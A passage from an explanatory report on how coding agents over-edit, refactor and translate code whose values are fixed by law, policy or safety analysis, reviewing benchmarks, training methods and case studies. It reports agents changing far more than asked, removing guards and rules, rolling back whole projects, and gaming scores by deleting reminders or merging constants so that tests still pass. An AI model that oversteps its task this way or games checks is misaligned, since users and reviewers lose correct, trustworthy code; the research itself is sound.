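A careful agent would now open HA-7 if it could, and tell the user that the analysis needs revision before anyone relies on the new limit. An agent that only changed the comment to "at most 2.5 degrees" to match the code would make the comment false, like the one Debian's patch left above line 247, and the build would still pass.

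With a link in the style of ReqToCode, the agent finds:

```
@TracesSafety(SR_14_LIMIT_MOVE_TO_0_6_DEGREES)
static final double MAX_MOVE_DEG = 0.6;
```

The agent can confirm that SR-14 exists and look it up. But if it changes only the constant's value, the build still passes, because the compiler checks the reference but not the meaning of the title. A reviewer at least sees a name containing 0.6 directly above a value of 2.5. If someone changes the requirement first, as Boeing did, the new title may change the constant's name and break the build. The agent can fix that in seconds by copying the new name, without considering the hazard.

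To protect the safety argument, the build would have to compare the limit in the code with the value assumed in the hazard analysis. A project could store both as data, much as PolicyEngine, a tax-and-benefit model, stores legal citations with its parameters. The build would then fail if the code used 2.5 and the approved analysis used 0.6. An agent with enough access could still change the value in the analysis to 2.5, so the project would also need a rule about who must approve that change.

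Such a check might not have stopped Boeing. Its engineers believed that high speed was the critical case, so they could have approved the old analysis again for the new limit. But they would have had to formally record that belief next to the 2.5-degree figure, where an FAA reviewer could have asked for the test that supported it.

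## Repairing a one-token bug: how much else models change, and whether training helps

Boeing's engineers meant to change the MCAS limit, but coding agents often change lines that nobody asked them to touch, and the meaning of some of those lines may be fixed by law, policy or safety analysis. This over-editing is hard to measure on real bugs, because a bug usually has several reasonable fixes and nobody knows which is smallest. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoided this problem by adding bugs to working code.

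They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. A script put one or two small faults into each function, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one, or swapping `max` for `min`. They kept a faulty function only if it failed its tests. Undoing the faults gives a known small repair. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

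### Excess edit distance

Let C be the faulty code, G the reference or "gold" repair, and M the model's repair. The distance d(X, Y) is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer one. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess edit distance is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

An excess of zero means that the model changed as much as the gold repair did.

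For example, here is a one-line version of the SNAP income test with a faulty comparison:

```
return income < 1.30 * poverty_line
```

The law excludes only households above the limit, so `<` should be `<=`. The line has six tokens and the gold repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/6, or 0.17. Suppose a model returns this instead:

```
if income is None:
    return False
return income <= 1.30 * poverty_line
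```

This version has 13 tokens. Changing the faulty line into it takes one replacement and seven insertions, so d(M, C) = 8/13, or 0.62, and E = 0.45. The extra check makes the code silently reject a household if nobody has entered its income yet, although the check looks like good practice. The original code stops with an error in that case.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the tests. They also measure added cognitive complexity, a score that rises when code gains branches or nested blocks.

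To test whether programmers also care about excess, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without being told which models wrote them. When a majority preferred one repair, it was the one with lower excess about 95 percent of the time for ease of review and about 97 percent of the time for faithfulness to the original. Added complexity matched their preferences less well, at around 70 percent. One annotator separately checked 100 repairs with high excess and found unnecessary changes in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, with four unclear cases. These studies are small, and the three developers knew the researchers personally, but the agreement is strong enough to trust excess as a guide to reviewing effort.

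### One line needed, sixty added

One function had an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

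The models also differed widely over all 400 functions. With a plain request to fix the code, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the lowest mean excess, 0.06, and passed the tests on 91 percent of functions. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the highest, 0.44, and passed on 71 percent. But models with similar pass rates could rewrite very different amounts. GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium, both without extended reasoning, each passed on about 80 percent, with mean excesses of 0.30 and 0.13. Larger models did not consistently make smaller edits, and reasoning before answering helped some models and hurt others.

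Models rewrote the most when the fault was in a slice, which selects part of a list. The mean excess for these faults was 0.35, even though models repaired 87 percent of them. Faults in list indexes and sort order followed, at 0.24 each. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such one-token faults can look like signs of a deeper problem, such as a missing check, so the model treats the surrounding code as unreliable. The slice result may not be very stable, because only three of the 400 functions had a slice fault. However, this comparison used a larger set of 2,000 faulty programs made from the same functions.

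They also sorted the unnecessary changes in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. The model had added defensive checks or fallbacks in 64 percent of these repairs, and had replaced the calculation instead of patching it in 63 percent. It had added features such as extra plot labels in about 24 percent, and backup data in 3 percent. A repair could fall into several categories.

The category that matters most for load-bearing code is "contract drift", which means changing a function's outputs or its effects on other parts of a system. It appeared in 35 percent of the 530 repairs. One function wrote CPU measurements to a file, with one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also changed the function to write all the measurements as a single list. The tests still passed, but a program that reads the file line by line could have stopped working. The 35 percent is approximate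 because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and five models that relabelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

### One extra clause in the request

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of a repair request in 50 settings, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. The plain version ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

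The clause reduced the excess in all 50 settings, and the mean fell from 0.195 to 0.131. Added complexity fell by 26.6 percent. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points on average and improved in 40 settings, which suggests that some failures came from models rewriting lines that already worked. The excess fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for GPT-5.5 at high effort but changed little for Claude Opus 4.7, where it was already low.

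Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the plain request. The instruction is to "complete" a function that is already complete, which could encourage additions. A developer who writes only "fix the comparison on line 12" might see less over-editing even without the clause, and so benefit less from adding it.

Stricter instructions worked better on Qwen3-14B, the only model on which Zhu and colleagues tested them. The original clause lowered the model's excess from 0.123 to 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines lowered it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79 and 81 percent. A fixed limit would be a bad rule for real projects, though, because a change in the law may require edits in several places.

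### Precise debugging under instructions to edit less

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, asked for minimal edits from the start and still found heavy over-editing. They had language models insert up to four one-line bugs into working programs, then asked nine models to repair them. They report the pass rate, recall (the share of bugs fixed) and edit precision (roughly the share of changed lines that were necessary to fix a bug). If a program has one bad line and a model rewrites ten lines to fix it, the precision is 10 percent. The benchmark tolerates slightly longer fixes, so a model may use three lines where one would be enough without losing points.

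GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76 percent of the programs with a precision of 40 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed 79 percent with a precision of 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar pass rate and a precision of 72 percent.

The figures are low partly because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. With those programs included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision is 50 percent and DeepSeek's is 56 percent. Newer models did somewhat better on a separate set of harder bugs, where GPT-5.5 reached 61 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 78 percent.

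Precision fell sharply when the prompt did not ask for minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20 percent. So the precision of some models depends on the user asking for minimal edits.

Coding agents usually run the tests and try again after a failure. Chai and colleagues found that extra attempts and test results raised the pass rate but did not improve precision. Claude Code, a full coding agent, reached only about 50 percent precision. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and a model can respond by rewriting more code.

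Over-editing visibly did harm in the failed repairs that fixed at least some of the bugs. In 39 percent of the failures that Chai and colleagues examined, the model fixed every original bug but introduced a new one.

### Training a model to change less

A request has to be repeated every time, so Zhu and colleagues tried to train the habit into a model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download and modify, on 4,141 faulty programs they had made. They then tested it on the same kinds of fault ("in-domain") and on 20 new kinds ("out-of-domain"), such as swapping `any` and `all` or changing where a count starts.

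They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the gold repair for each faulty program.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning lets the model write eight repairs, discards those that fail, and trains it on the three with the smallest edits.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) also starts with eight attempts. It trains the model to prefer the passing repair with the smallest edit over the one with the largest.
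- Reinforcement learning lets the model write 16 repairs, gives each a score, and makes repairs like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

For reinforcement learning, the score, or reward, was

0.1 − E if the repair passed the tests,
−0.2 if it failed.

In the SNAP example, the one-token repair would score 0.1. The version with the extra check for missing income has an excess of 0.45, so it would score −0.35, which is worse than failing. At an excess of 0.3, a working repair would score the same as a failed one. For a function of 110 tokens, the average in the main benchmark, that is about 48 unnecessary tokens.

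| Method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6 percent.

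The model trained with supervised fine-tuning scores very well on familiar faults but fails to repair more than half of the new ones. Its very small amount of unneeded change on the new faults is measured only on the repairs that passed. The model also lost almost half of its general coding score. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it overfitted, learning the particular faults in its training data instead of how to repair code. The training made this easy because each example had one accepted answer, which was to undo a change the script had made, so a model could do well by recognizing and reversing those changes.

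Rejection-sampled fine-tuning applied the same training technique to repairs the model had written itself, and its pass rate held up on new faults. This suggests that relying on a single scripted answer caused much of the problem. But even the smallest repairs the model wrote were often bulky, so it learned less restraint than the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning let the model try many repairs, including ones no script had written, and rewarded those that both passed and stayed small.

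The table doesn't include an untrained model for comparison on new faults, but a second experiment, with exactly one fault in every program, does. The untrained model passed 74.5 percent with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it passed 75.3 percent with an excess of 0.024. Training made the repairs much smaller without making the model noticeably better at finding bugs.

The trained model also made smaller edits when repairing real bugs in Java programs, changing 35 tokens per repair on average, down from 52 before training. It solved only 7 percent of those bugs, about the same as before, so this result is based on a few easy cases.

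Fine-tuning may work better if it marks what the model should leave alone. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) aligns each faulty program with its repair and signals to the model which tokens to preserve. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised pass rates by up to 65.6 percent in relative terms and reduced average edit distance by up to 32.6 percent.

### Rewarding small edits only among correct repairs

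Most training for code repair rewards correctness alone, which can make over-editing worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on faulty programs in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Before training, 57 percent of the model's repairs passed the tests, and 37 percent passed while changing no more than the reference repair did. After training on correctness alone, the first figure rose to 68 percent and the second fell to 8 percent.

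Their method, PRepair, adds a penalty for large edits. The model first makes its own training data by inserting bugs into correct programs, and then writes a group of repairs for each one. A repair earns

1 − β × P if it is correct,
0 if it is wrong.

P lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the edit is compared with the other correct repairs in the group. The penalty applies only when enough of the group is correct, so training focuses on fixing the bug while the model still often fails to do so. In their best Python setting, β was 0.05 and the penalty began once 80 percent of the group was correct.

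Every correct repair therefore receives a reward of at least 0.95, so even a large correct edit scores higher than a wrong one. The small penalty matters because training compares repairs with each other, and when nearly all of them are correct, edit size is the main remaining difference. PRepair computes the reward without a reference repair, which makes it easier to use on code whose smallest fix is unknown. On Verilog, it reached a pass rate of 69 percent, and 68 percent of attempts were both correct and minimal.

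One of Ke and colleagues' examples resembles a legal rounding rule. A function should round numbers ending in .5 away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but the faulty code rounded both towards zero. The model trained only on correctness rewrote the function in a few lines, but the new version still rounded −14.5 to −14 and no longer handled empty input. The model trained with PRepair swapped the two rounding calls and changed nothing else.

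### Larger projects and longer patches

All of these training results concern single functions, but coding agents usually work on whole repositories. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful repository patches from 28 systems with the developers' own. The median system made 122 percent more changes than the developers did. Asking for minimal patches hardly helped, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' tests on short functions. Training a separate small model to shorten patches after an agent had written them worked better. With it, the average patch went from 242 percent more changes than the developers' to 4 percent more, and the number of solved tasks did not fall.

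Patch size can be misleading, however. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On a benchmark of Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61 percent of the extra edits were in tests and 13 percent were in documentation, which reviewers may welcome.

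Goel and colleagues then removed each block of new code in turn and reran the task's tests. On average, the tests still passed without 11 percent of an agent's blocks, a slightly smaller share than in the developers' patches. When they also checked behaviour that the tests did not cover, the agents did worse than the developers. Of the apparently unnecessary blocks that they could check, 89 percent changed how the program behaved, so a reviewer can't safely skip them. Half of those changes had no counterpart in the developer's patch.

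Studies differ somewhat on where the surplus comes from. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, attribute it to abandoned experiments that an agent does not remove. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three attempts, but only three of those lines were necessary. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83 percent of 3,987 unnecessary blocks while writing their intended fix, and only 154 (about 4 percent) while debugging. The two explanations overlap if some of those intended fixes were early attempts that the agent later replaced.

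Goel and colleagues tried to clean up patches by deleting any code that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests could pass without. This removed 67 percent of the unnecessary code, but more than half of what it deleted was necessary, mostly code whose behavior no available test exercised. If an agent had just added the SNAP cap for Guam, this procedure would delete it.

They also asked the models to justify each block of their patches and remove any they couldn't defend. The models found only 36 percent of the unnecessary code this way, but about two thirds of their deletions were right. This method can also help preserve code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis, because a model that knows about section 2014 can cite it as the reason to keep the cap.

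### When the smallest edit does the damage

None of the 400 functions in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark contains a constant set by law or safety analysis. Some of the injected faults changed a number, but every faulty program failed a test, and the model had a description of what the function should do. A model working on a benefits program with an unexplained 1.30 in it may have neither a failing test nor a description.

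Excess edit distance also gives every token the same weight. If a model fixes the comparison in the SNAP example but also changes 1.30 to 1.50, it replaces two of the six tokens when the fix needed only one, so its excess is 0.17. That is a better score than the 0.45 for adding a check for missing income, although the new number would admit households that the law excludes. In a function of average length, changing one extra number adds less than 0.01 to the excess.

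Even small repairs in the benchmark can change behaviour. Among the 1,432 passing repairs whose excess was above zero but no more than 0.1, about 18 percent had contract drift. Across all 8,195 passing repairs, the 530 with the most rewriting accounted for only about one in eight cases of contract drift, so a reviewer who looked closely only at large diffs would miss most cases.

Asking or training an agent to preserve existing code should still protect some code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis, because the agent changes fewer lines. It helps less when the task is to simplify or refactor working code, since that means changing the original. A benchmark for preserving legally or otherwise fixed code would need to mark the tokens that the governing source fixes and count every change to them, however small the patch.

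## Asking models to simplify working code

When a user asks an agent to simplify working code, the agent should change the code without changing its behaviour. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often models succeed.

They took 364 Python programs from three public collections: all 164 functions in HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 longer programs from APPS. Six language models rewrote each program twice, once to simplify it and once to make it faster, which gave

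364 × 6 × 2 = 4,368 refactorings.

The simplification prompt included instructions to remove redundancy and make the code more concise. It also included a fallback: "If you cannot safely simplify, output the original program/function unchanged." Unchanged code counts as correct, so a model could have got a perfect score by returning the original every time.

### Comparing old and new code on generated inputs

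Dristi and Dwyer checked the rewrites by differential fuzzing, that is, by running two versions of a program on the same automatically generated inputs and comparing the outputs. The inputs must be valid for the program, so they have to follow written rules, such as that a list may contain only positive numbers. For these collections, GPT-4 had proposed the rules in an earlier study and people had checked them. The tool Atheris then generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each longer program. A refactoring counted as non-equivalent if the outputs differed even once.

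Whether this catches an altered threshold depends on how many inputs give a different answer. Suppose a function checks whether someone living alone is within the SNAP gross-income limit of $1,729 a month, and a fuzzer picks whole-dollar incomes evenly from $0 to $9,999. If a rewrite changes 1.30 to 1.50, it gives wrong answers for 266 of those 10,000 incomes, and 2,000 inputs will almost certainly include one of them. If a rewrite changes `<=` to `<`, only an income of exactly $1,729 gives a different answer. The chance of hitting it is

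1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18 percent.

Real fuzzers don't choose inputs evenly, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. But no number of inputs would reveal that the two 130 percent limits had been merged.

Dristi and Dwyer dropped rewrites that timed out or did not compile. Of the 3,538 left, 933 (26 percent) changed the program's behaviour. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19 percent, and Codestral the highest, at 35 percent. Of the 933, 202 (22 percent) still passed the collections' own tests, so about 6 percent of the 3,538 rewrites changed behaviour without failing a test.

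More tests did not help much. APPS has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three, yet the tests missed a slightly larger share of the altered programs in APPS. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests exercise the same paths through the code.

The researchers expected simplification to be easier than optimization, but across all six models it changed the code's behaviour about as often. GPT-4o was an exception. On HumanEval, it changed the behaviour of 9 percent of the functions it simplified and 20 percent of those it tried to optimize, and simplification was also safer on the other two collections.

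All six models are old or small by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's agents probably break short functions like these much less often. The share of errors that the tests missed may have changed less, since it depends partly on the tests. It could be higher for a stronger model if its remaining mistakes are subtle.

The prompt also told the models not to include comments. If a model had therefore deleted the comment "7 U.S.C. 2014(c)(2)" from above a constant, it would have removed the only link to the statute, and the fuzzer would still have recorded the refactoring as equivalent.

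### Refactoring whole projects

Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents on refactoring tasks taken from real projects. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses changes developers made to single methods in Java projects, such as splitting a long method in two. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) use much larger changes in several programming languages.

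| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor | 1,099, in Java | The project compiles, its tests pass, and a checker finds the requested refactoring | 75.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex, on a sample of 200) |
| CodeTaste | 100, averaging 92 files | The share of pattern rules that the new code satisfies, or zero if the tests get worse | 69.6% (GPT-5.2, with detailed instructions) |
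| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170, averaging 11.5 source files | Every test passes | 41.2% (GPT-5.2) |

The top scores all belong to models from late 2025. The *CodeTaste* leaderboard, run by LogicStar, a company that helped build the benchmark, covers only the same five models as the paper. Current agents would probably score higher on all three.

Unlike Dristi and Dwyer's study, SWE-Refactor gives no credit for leaving the code unchanged, because its checker looks for the requested change. This check is needed because the tests alone were easy to pass. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini write code and another review it. Some of the failed attempts were empty methods, which compiled and passed every test even though any thresholds in the original code were gone. Xu and colleagues had already excluded refactorings of code that no test runs, so a test can evidently run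 a method without checking what it does.

The checker caught the empty methods because they lacked the structure of the requested refactoring. Xu and colleagues also intend it to rule out other functional changes. But it works by recognizing kinds of restructuring, and it's not clear that it would reject a method if an agent moved it correctly but changed 1.30 to 1.50. The benchmark would probably catch that change only if the project had a test for the limit.

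GPT-5.1-Codex completed 83 percent of the single-step refactorings in the sample but only 13 of the 33 that combined two steps, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class. In most of the failures, it did only part of what the prompt asked or did something else instead.

### Counting failures without asking which tests fail

CodeTaste scores an agent's patch with two kinds of rules that an AI agent wrote for each task. A "reductive" rule describes a pattern that should disappear, such as calls to an old helper function. An "additive" rule describes one that should appear, such as calls to its replacement. A task has about 81 rules on average. The score is

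alignment = T × R,

where R is the share of rules that the patch satisfies, and T is 1 if the tests are no worse than before and 0 otherwise.

The definition of "no worse" is lenient. Thillen and colleagues run the tests five times on the original code and five times on the developer's refactored version. They accept any patch with no more failures, and no fewer passes, than the worst of those ten runs. Suppose 3 of a project's 1,000 tests fail on the original code and 5 fail on the developer's version. An agent can then break two tests that used to pass and still get T = 1. One of them could be the test that checks that families over the income limit don't get free lunches, because the criterion depends on how many tests fail, not which ones.

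One reason for this leniency is that large projects often have tests that fail at random or were already failing, and a strict criterion would count those failures against the agent. Thillen and colleagues accepted projects in which as few as 30 percent of the tests passed, but a test that already fails can't reveal that an agent has changed a threshold.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89 percent of the rules and passed the test criterion on 76 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent and 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thillen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to editing style. GPT-5.2 made individual edits, while Sonnet ran search-and-replace commands across the project, though it also ran the tests more often. Replacing every `family_size` with `household_size` would also rename the ones that refer to a family under the school-meal rules.

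In a second version of the benchmark, the agent gets only a short description of a problem area, averaging 38 characters, and has to decide what to refactor. GPT-5.2 scored 7.9 percent when it started editing straight away, 15.1 percent when it wrote a plan first, and 20.6 percent when a judge with access to the developer's solution chose among several of its plans. The benchmark measures agreement with one developer's choice, so refactorings that didn't match it weren't necessarily bad. But some of the patches that Thillen and colleagues examined clearly were. Agents had fixated on a typo in a class name, or had left the project broken after replacing text everywhere.

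### When a test checks an unstated requirement

SWE-Bench ProMax has the strictest test criterion, because one failure is enough to reject a patch. One of its tasks is to move 244 files of F Prime, NASA's flight software framework, to a new shared header file without changing the program's behaviour.

Agents usually failed these tasks by stopping too early. They edited the central files but did not update all the callers, configuration files and test data. When law, policy or safety analysis fixes what code means, a partial refactoring can be worse than none. Suppose an agent moves an income limit into a configuration file but one function keeps its own copy. The two values match at first, and the tests may pass. But when the law changes, whoever updates the configuration file will leave the function's copy out of date.

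Shi and colleagues also had experts remove benchmark tests that were too narrow, because they accepted only one implementation, or too broad, because they checked behaviour beyond the scope of the refactoring. They cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, that found overly narrow tests in 35.5 percent of the unsolved tasks it examined and overly broad tests in 18.8 percent.

The experts then rewrote each task description to state what should change and which behaviour to preserve, until "no unstated requirements" remained. This is a fair way to compare agents, but it excludes the situation where load-bearing code is most at risk. The cap on SNAP limits for Guam, for example, is an unstated requirement for anyone who sees only the code and the request. A curator could reasonably delete a test for the cap as too broad if the task description didn't mention it. Mentioning it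 would give the agent a warning that a real user might not think to give.

### Refactoring in the middle of a bug fix

Agents also refactor code when asked to do something else, which *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls tangled refactoring. In the paper's example, an agent asked to delete three lines of dead code changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. The project's developers compared the result to a buffer overflow, a serious kind of security flaw.

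Tian and colleagues found that agents refactored less often than developers did. They examined 3,691 patches that three agent systems, each using 12 different models, had written for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. About 21 percent of the agents' patches contained at least one refactoring, compared with 37 percent of the developers' patches for the same issues. In 11 percent of cases, the agent refactored and the developer did not.

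This is compatible with the finding that agents change more lines than developers, because much of what agents add is defensive checks and tests rather than refactoring. The count also excludes two extreme patches in which an agent rolled a whole project back to an earlier version, changing 476 files in one and 111 in the other. The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer agents may behave differently.

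Tian and colleagues found that patches with tangled refactoring had 58 percent lower odds of compiling, after adjusting for task difficulty, model, patch size and other factors. For a patch that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of compiling, that lowers the chance to about 30 percent. They found no significant link between refactoring in general and solving the issue, but patches that restructured whole methods were less likely to compile and less likely to solve the issue.

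A compile failure is easy to notice and stops the change from going further. Removals are more worrying when the code's meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis. Patches whose refactoring removed something, such as a parameter, were more likely to compile and pass the tests. This finding rests on 114 patches, and the removals may not have caused the success. Still, an agent that learns from test results could conclude that deleting code is safe, and no test would fail if the deleted code had a legal purpose that the tests didn't cover.

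Tian and colleagues also built a tool, RefUntangle, to clean up these patches. A language model reads the issue and the patch, then classifies each refactoring by whether the fix needs it and whether it is safe. The tool keeps refactorings that are necessary and safe, repairs those that are necessary but unsafe, and undoes all unnecessary ones. A second step writes the corrected patch.

The share of patches that compiled rose from 19 to 47 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing both steps, and from 20 to 30 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Only 16 of 370 repaired patches solved their issue with Gemini, and 6 of 476 with DeepSeek. Tian and colleagues left out patches that had already solved their issue, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the tool would damage patches that already worked. DeepSeek flagged an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 71 percent of the patches it assessed and Gemini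 in 50 percent, but the study has no large-scale human check of which was more accurate.

In one case, an agent using GPT-4o correctly added an option to Gson, a Java library, but also overwrote the top of a file with an unrelated test class, deleting the copyright notice and the line declaring the file's package. The patch failed to compile because of the missing package line and the duplicate class, and RefUntangle restored the notice when it repaired these errors. Because the notice was a comment, the code would have compiled and passed its tests if the agent had deleted only that.

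RefUntangle's first question helps protect code whose meaning is fixed by law because the model can answer it without knowing the law. If an agent merged the two food-programme limits while fixing an unrelated bug, the tool should undo the change as unnecessary, even if the model wrongly thought it was safe. This protection is lost when the user asks the agent to tidy up the constants, because merging the limits then looks like part of the task.

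### Removed guards, and style rules that reward tidying

In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) name one of the five losses described at the start, the removal of a check. Their benchmark covers bug fixing, writing tests, responding to code review and fixing style problems. They had a language model sort 100 of the benchmark's incorrect patches into six classes. One class, "Guard/safety-net removal or inversion", covers deleting or reversing checks that protect correctness or security. Examples include deleting a check that a user's account is active or has a usable password.

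The class is more useful as a label than as evidence of how often agents remove guards. Most of the patches came from small, older models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had deliberately planted bugs in others. The largest class was patches that changed more than necessary. Sonwane and colleagues also kept only patches they knew were incorrect, so if an agent removed a check that no test covered, its patch would have counted as a success and been left out.

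The style tasks can actively encourage the wrong edit. The agent gets a list of about nine warnings from a style checker and has to fix them. Its score is

(warnings fixed − new warnings) ÷ original warnings

if all the project's tests pass, and zero if any test fails. An agent that fixes eight of nine warnings and introduces one new one scores 7/9, or 78 percent. The best average for Python was 61 percent, by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

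Some of the warnings target code that often contains values fixed by law, policy or safety analysis. One C++ rule flags "magic numbers", meaning unexplained numbers in the code. Naming a value such as 1.30 often improves the code, because the definition is a natural place for a citation. But an agent that finds two unexplained 1.30s can clear both warnings with one shared constant, and will get the same score as if it had defined two. A Java rule flags repeated text values, which could lead an agent to merge two uses of "household" that have different legal meanings.

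The Python list includes a rule called `fixme`, which flags comments marked as unfinished work. The quickest way to clear the warning is to delete the comment. If the comment is "FIXME: limit changes every October 1, see section 2014", the agent gains a point by deleting this reminder, and the tests still pass.

### Checking a value against its source

Each of these measures compares the new code with something that already exists. Differential fuzzing uses the old program's outputs, the test suites use answers their writers considered right at the time, and CodeTaste's rules depend on what one developer did. None of the measures checks a value against the law, policy or safety analysis that fixes it.

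Checking a refactoring for equivalence can reward an agent for preserving a mistake. Suppose the code still applies the old 130 percent limit to the Commodity Supplemental Food Program, where the limit is now 150 percent. A refactoring that keeps 130 would pass the comparison, while an agent that read the current regulation and corrected the figure would fail. Silently correcting the figure during a refactoring would be bad practice anyway, but an agent that left it alone and warned the user would get no credit for the warning. If the developer had wrongly merged two limits, CodeTaste could also penalize an agent for correctly keeping them separate, because a reductive rule might treat the separate constants as a pattern to eliminate.

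A common measure would not solve this by itself. In *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies, found that they used "accuracy" to mean different things, and called for a standard definition. A standard that combined the existing measures would still treat the current program or a developer's patch as the right answer.

Differential fuzzing could test for merged limits if the benchmark also included a change in the law. After the agent finished refactoring, the evaluator would give a programmer an amendment such as "the SNAP gross-income limit rises to 150 percent". The programmer would apply it to both the original and the refactored code, and the fuzzer would compare the results. If the agent had merged the limits and the programmer changed only the shared constant, the refactored code would also raise the school-lunch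 limit, and the outputs would differ for every family whose income fell between the old school-lunch limit and the new one. Writing such amendments would require knowing which provision governs each value, which none of these benchmarks records.

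## Moving a shopping-mall management system to a new language: the rules that were lost

An agent that translates a program into another language writes all of the new code, so it can lose a rule without deleting any existing code. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had an agent translate parts of an old business system, then checked by hand which of the system's rules the new code preserved.

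The shopping-mall management system calculates what each store owes for water and energy and handles the mall's purchasing, among other tasks. It has been in use for over two decades and has more than 200 clients. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The new version was to be in C#, which Microsoft still supports.

### Cataloguing the rules first

The researchers chose 12 features, ranging from a list of brands to a purchase-request workflow of almost 12,000 lines. Before the agent started, Alves, who maintains the system, catalogued 160 rules and 171 database operations in the old code. A rule was any validation, calculation or restriction, and a database operation was any instruction that read or changed stored data.

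Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, then translated each feature in its own folder. Each folder held the old code, a template for the new project, and instruction files named CLAUDE.md that described both. The agent could reread files and revise its work, but it got one standard prompt per feature and no human feedback. The 12 translations took 59 minutes and cost about $50 in total.

A rule counted as kept only if the new version behaved exactly like the old one, for instance by rejecting the same inputs for the same reasons. To check the database operations, the researchers ran both versions through the same scenario and compared the stored records.

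| Features | Rules kept | Database operations kept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 simple | 33 of 40 | 35 of 35 | 92% |
| 4 medium | 52 of 61 | 50 of 65 | 81% |
| 2 complex | 25 of 59 | 36 of 71 | 47% |
| All 12 | 110 of 160 | 121 of 171 | 70% |

Of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out in 94 and written something incorrectly in six. The largest group, 42 failures, involved neighbouring parts of a feature, such as data imports, reports and e-mail notifications. Omissions like these are hard to catch in review because the program looks complete to someone who reads only the new C# code. When an agent deletes a check during a refactoring, by contrast, the diff shows the deleted line.

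### Four rules lost from simple features

The agent lost seven rules from the simple features, and Alves and colleagues describe four of them.

The first concerns the list of consumption types, such as water, energy and gas. The old code that fetches this list has an optional yes-or-no parameter, `NaoEnergia` ("not energy"), which leaves energy out of the list when set to yes. The agent didn't carry this over. Screens that use the full list still work, but a screen that needs the list without energy can't request it.

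The second rule stops users from deleting certain consumption codes. Some of these are system defaults, and others depend on the variable `cfg_codigotr`, which the program loads from the database when it starts. An agent reading the source code can see the variable but not its value, so it can't tell which code the rule protects, and the protected code may differ between clients. In the new version, a user can delete a code that the old system protected.

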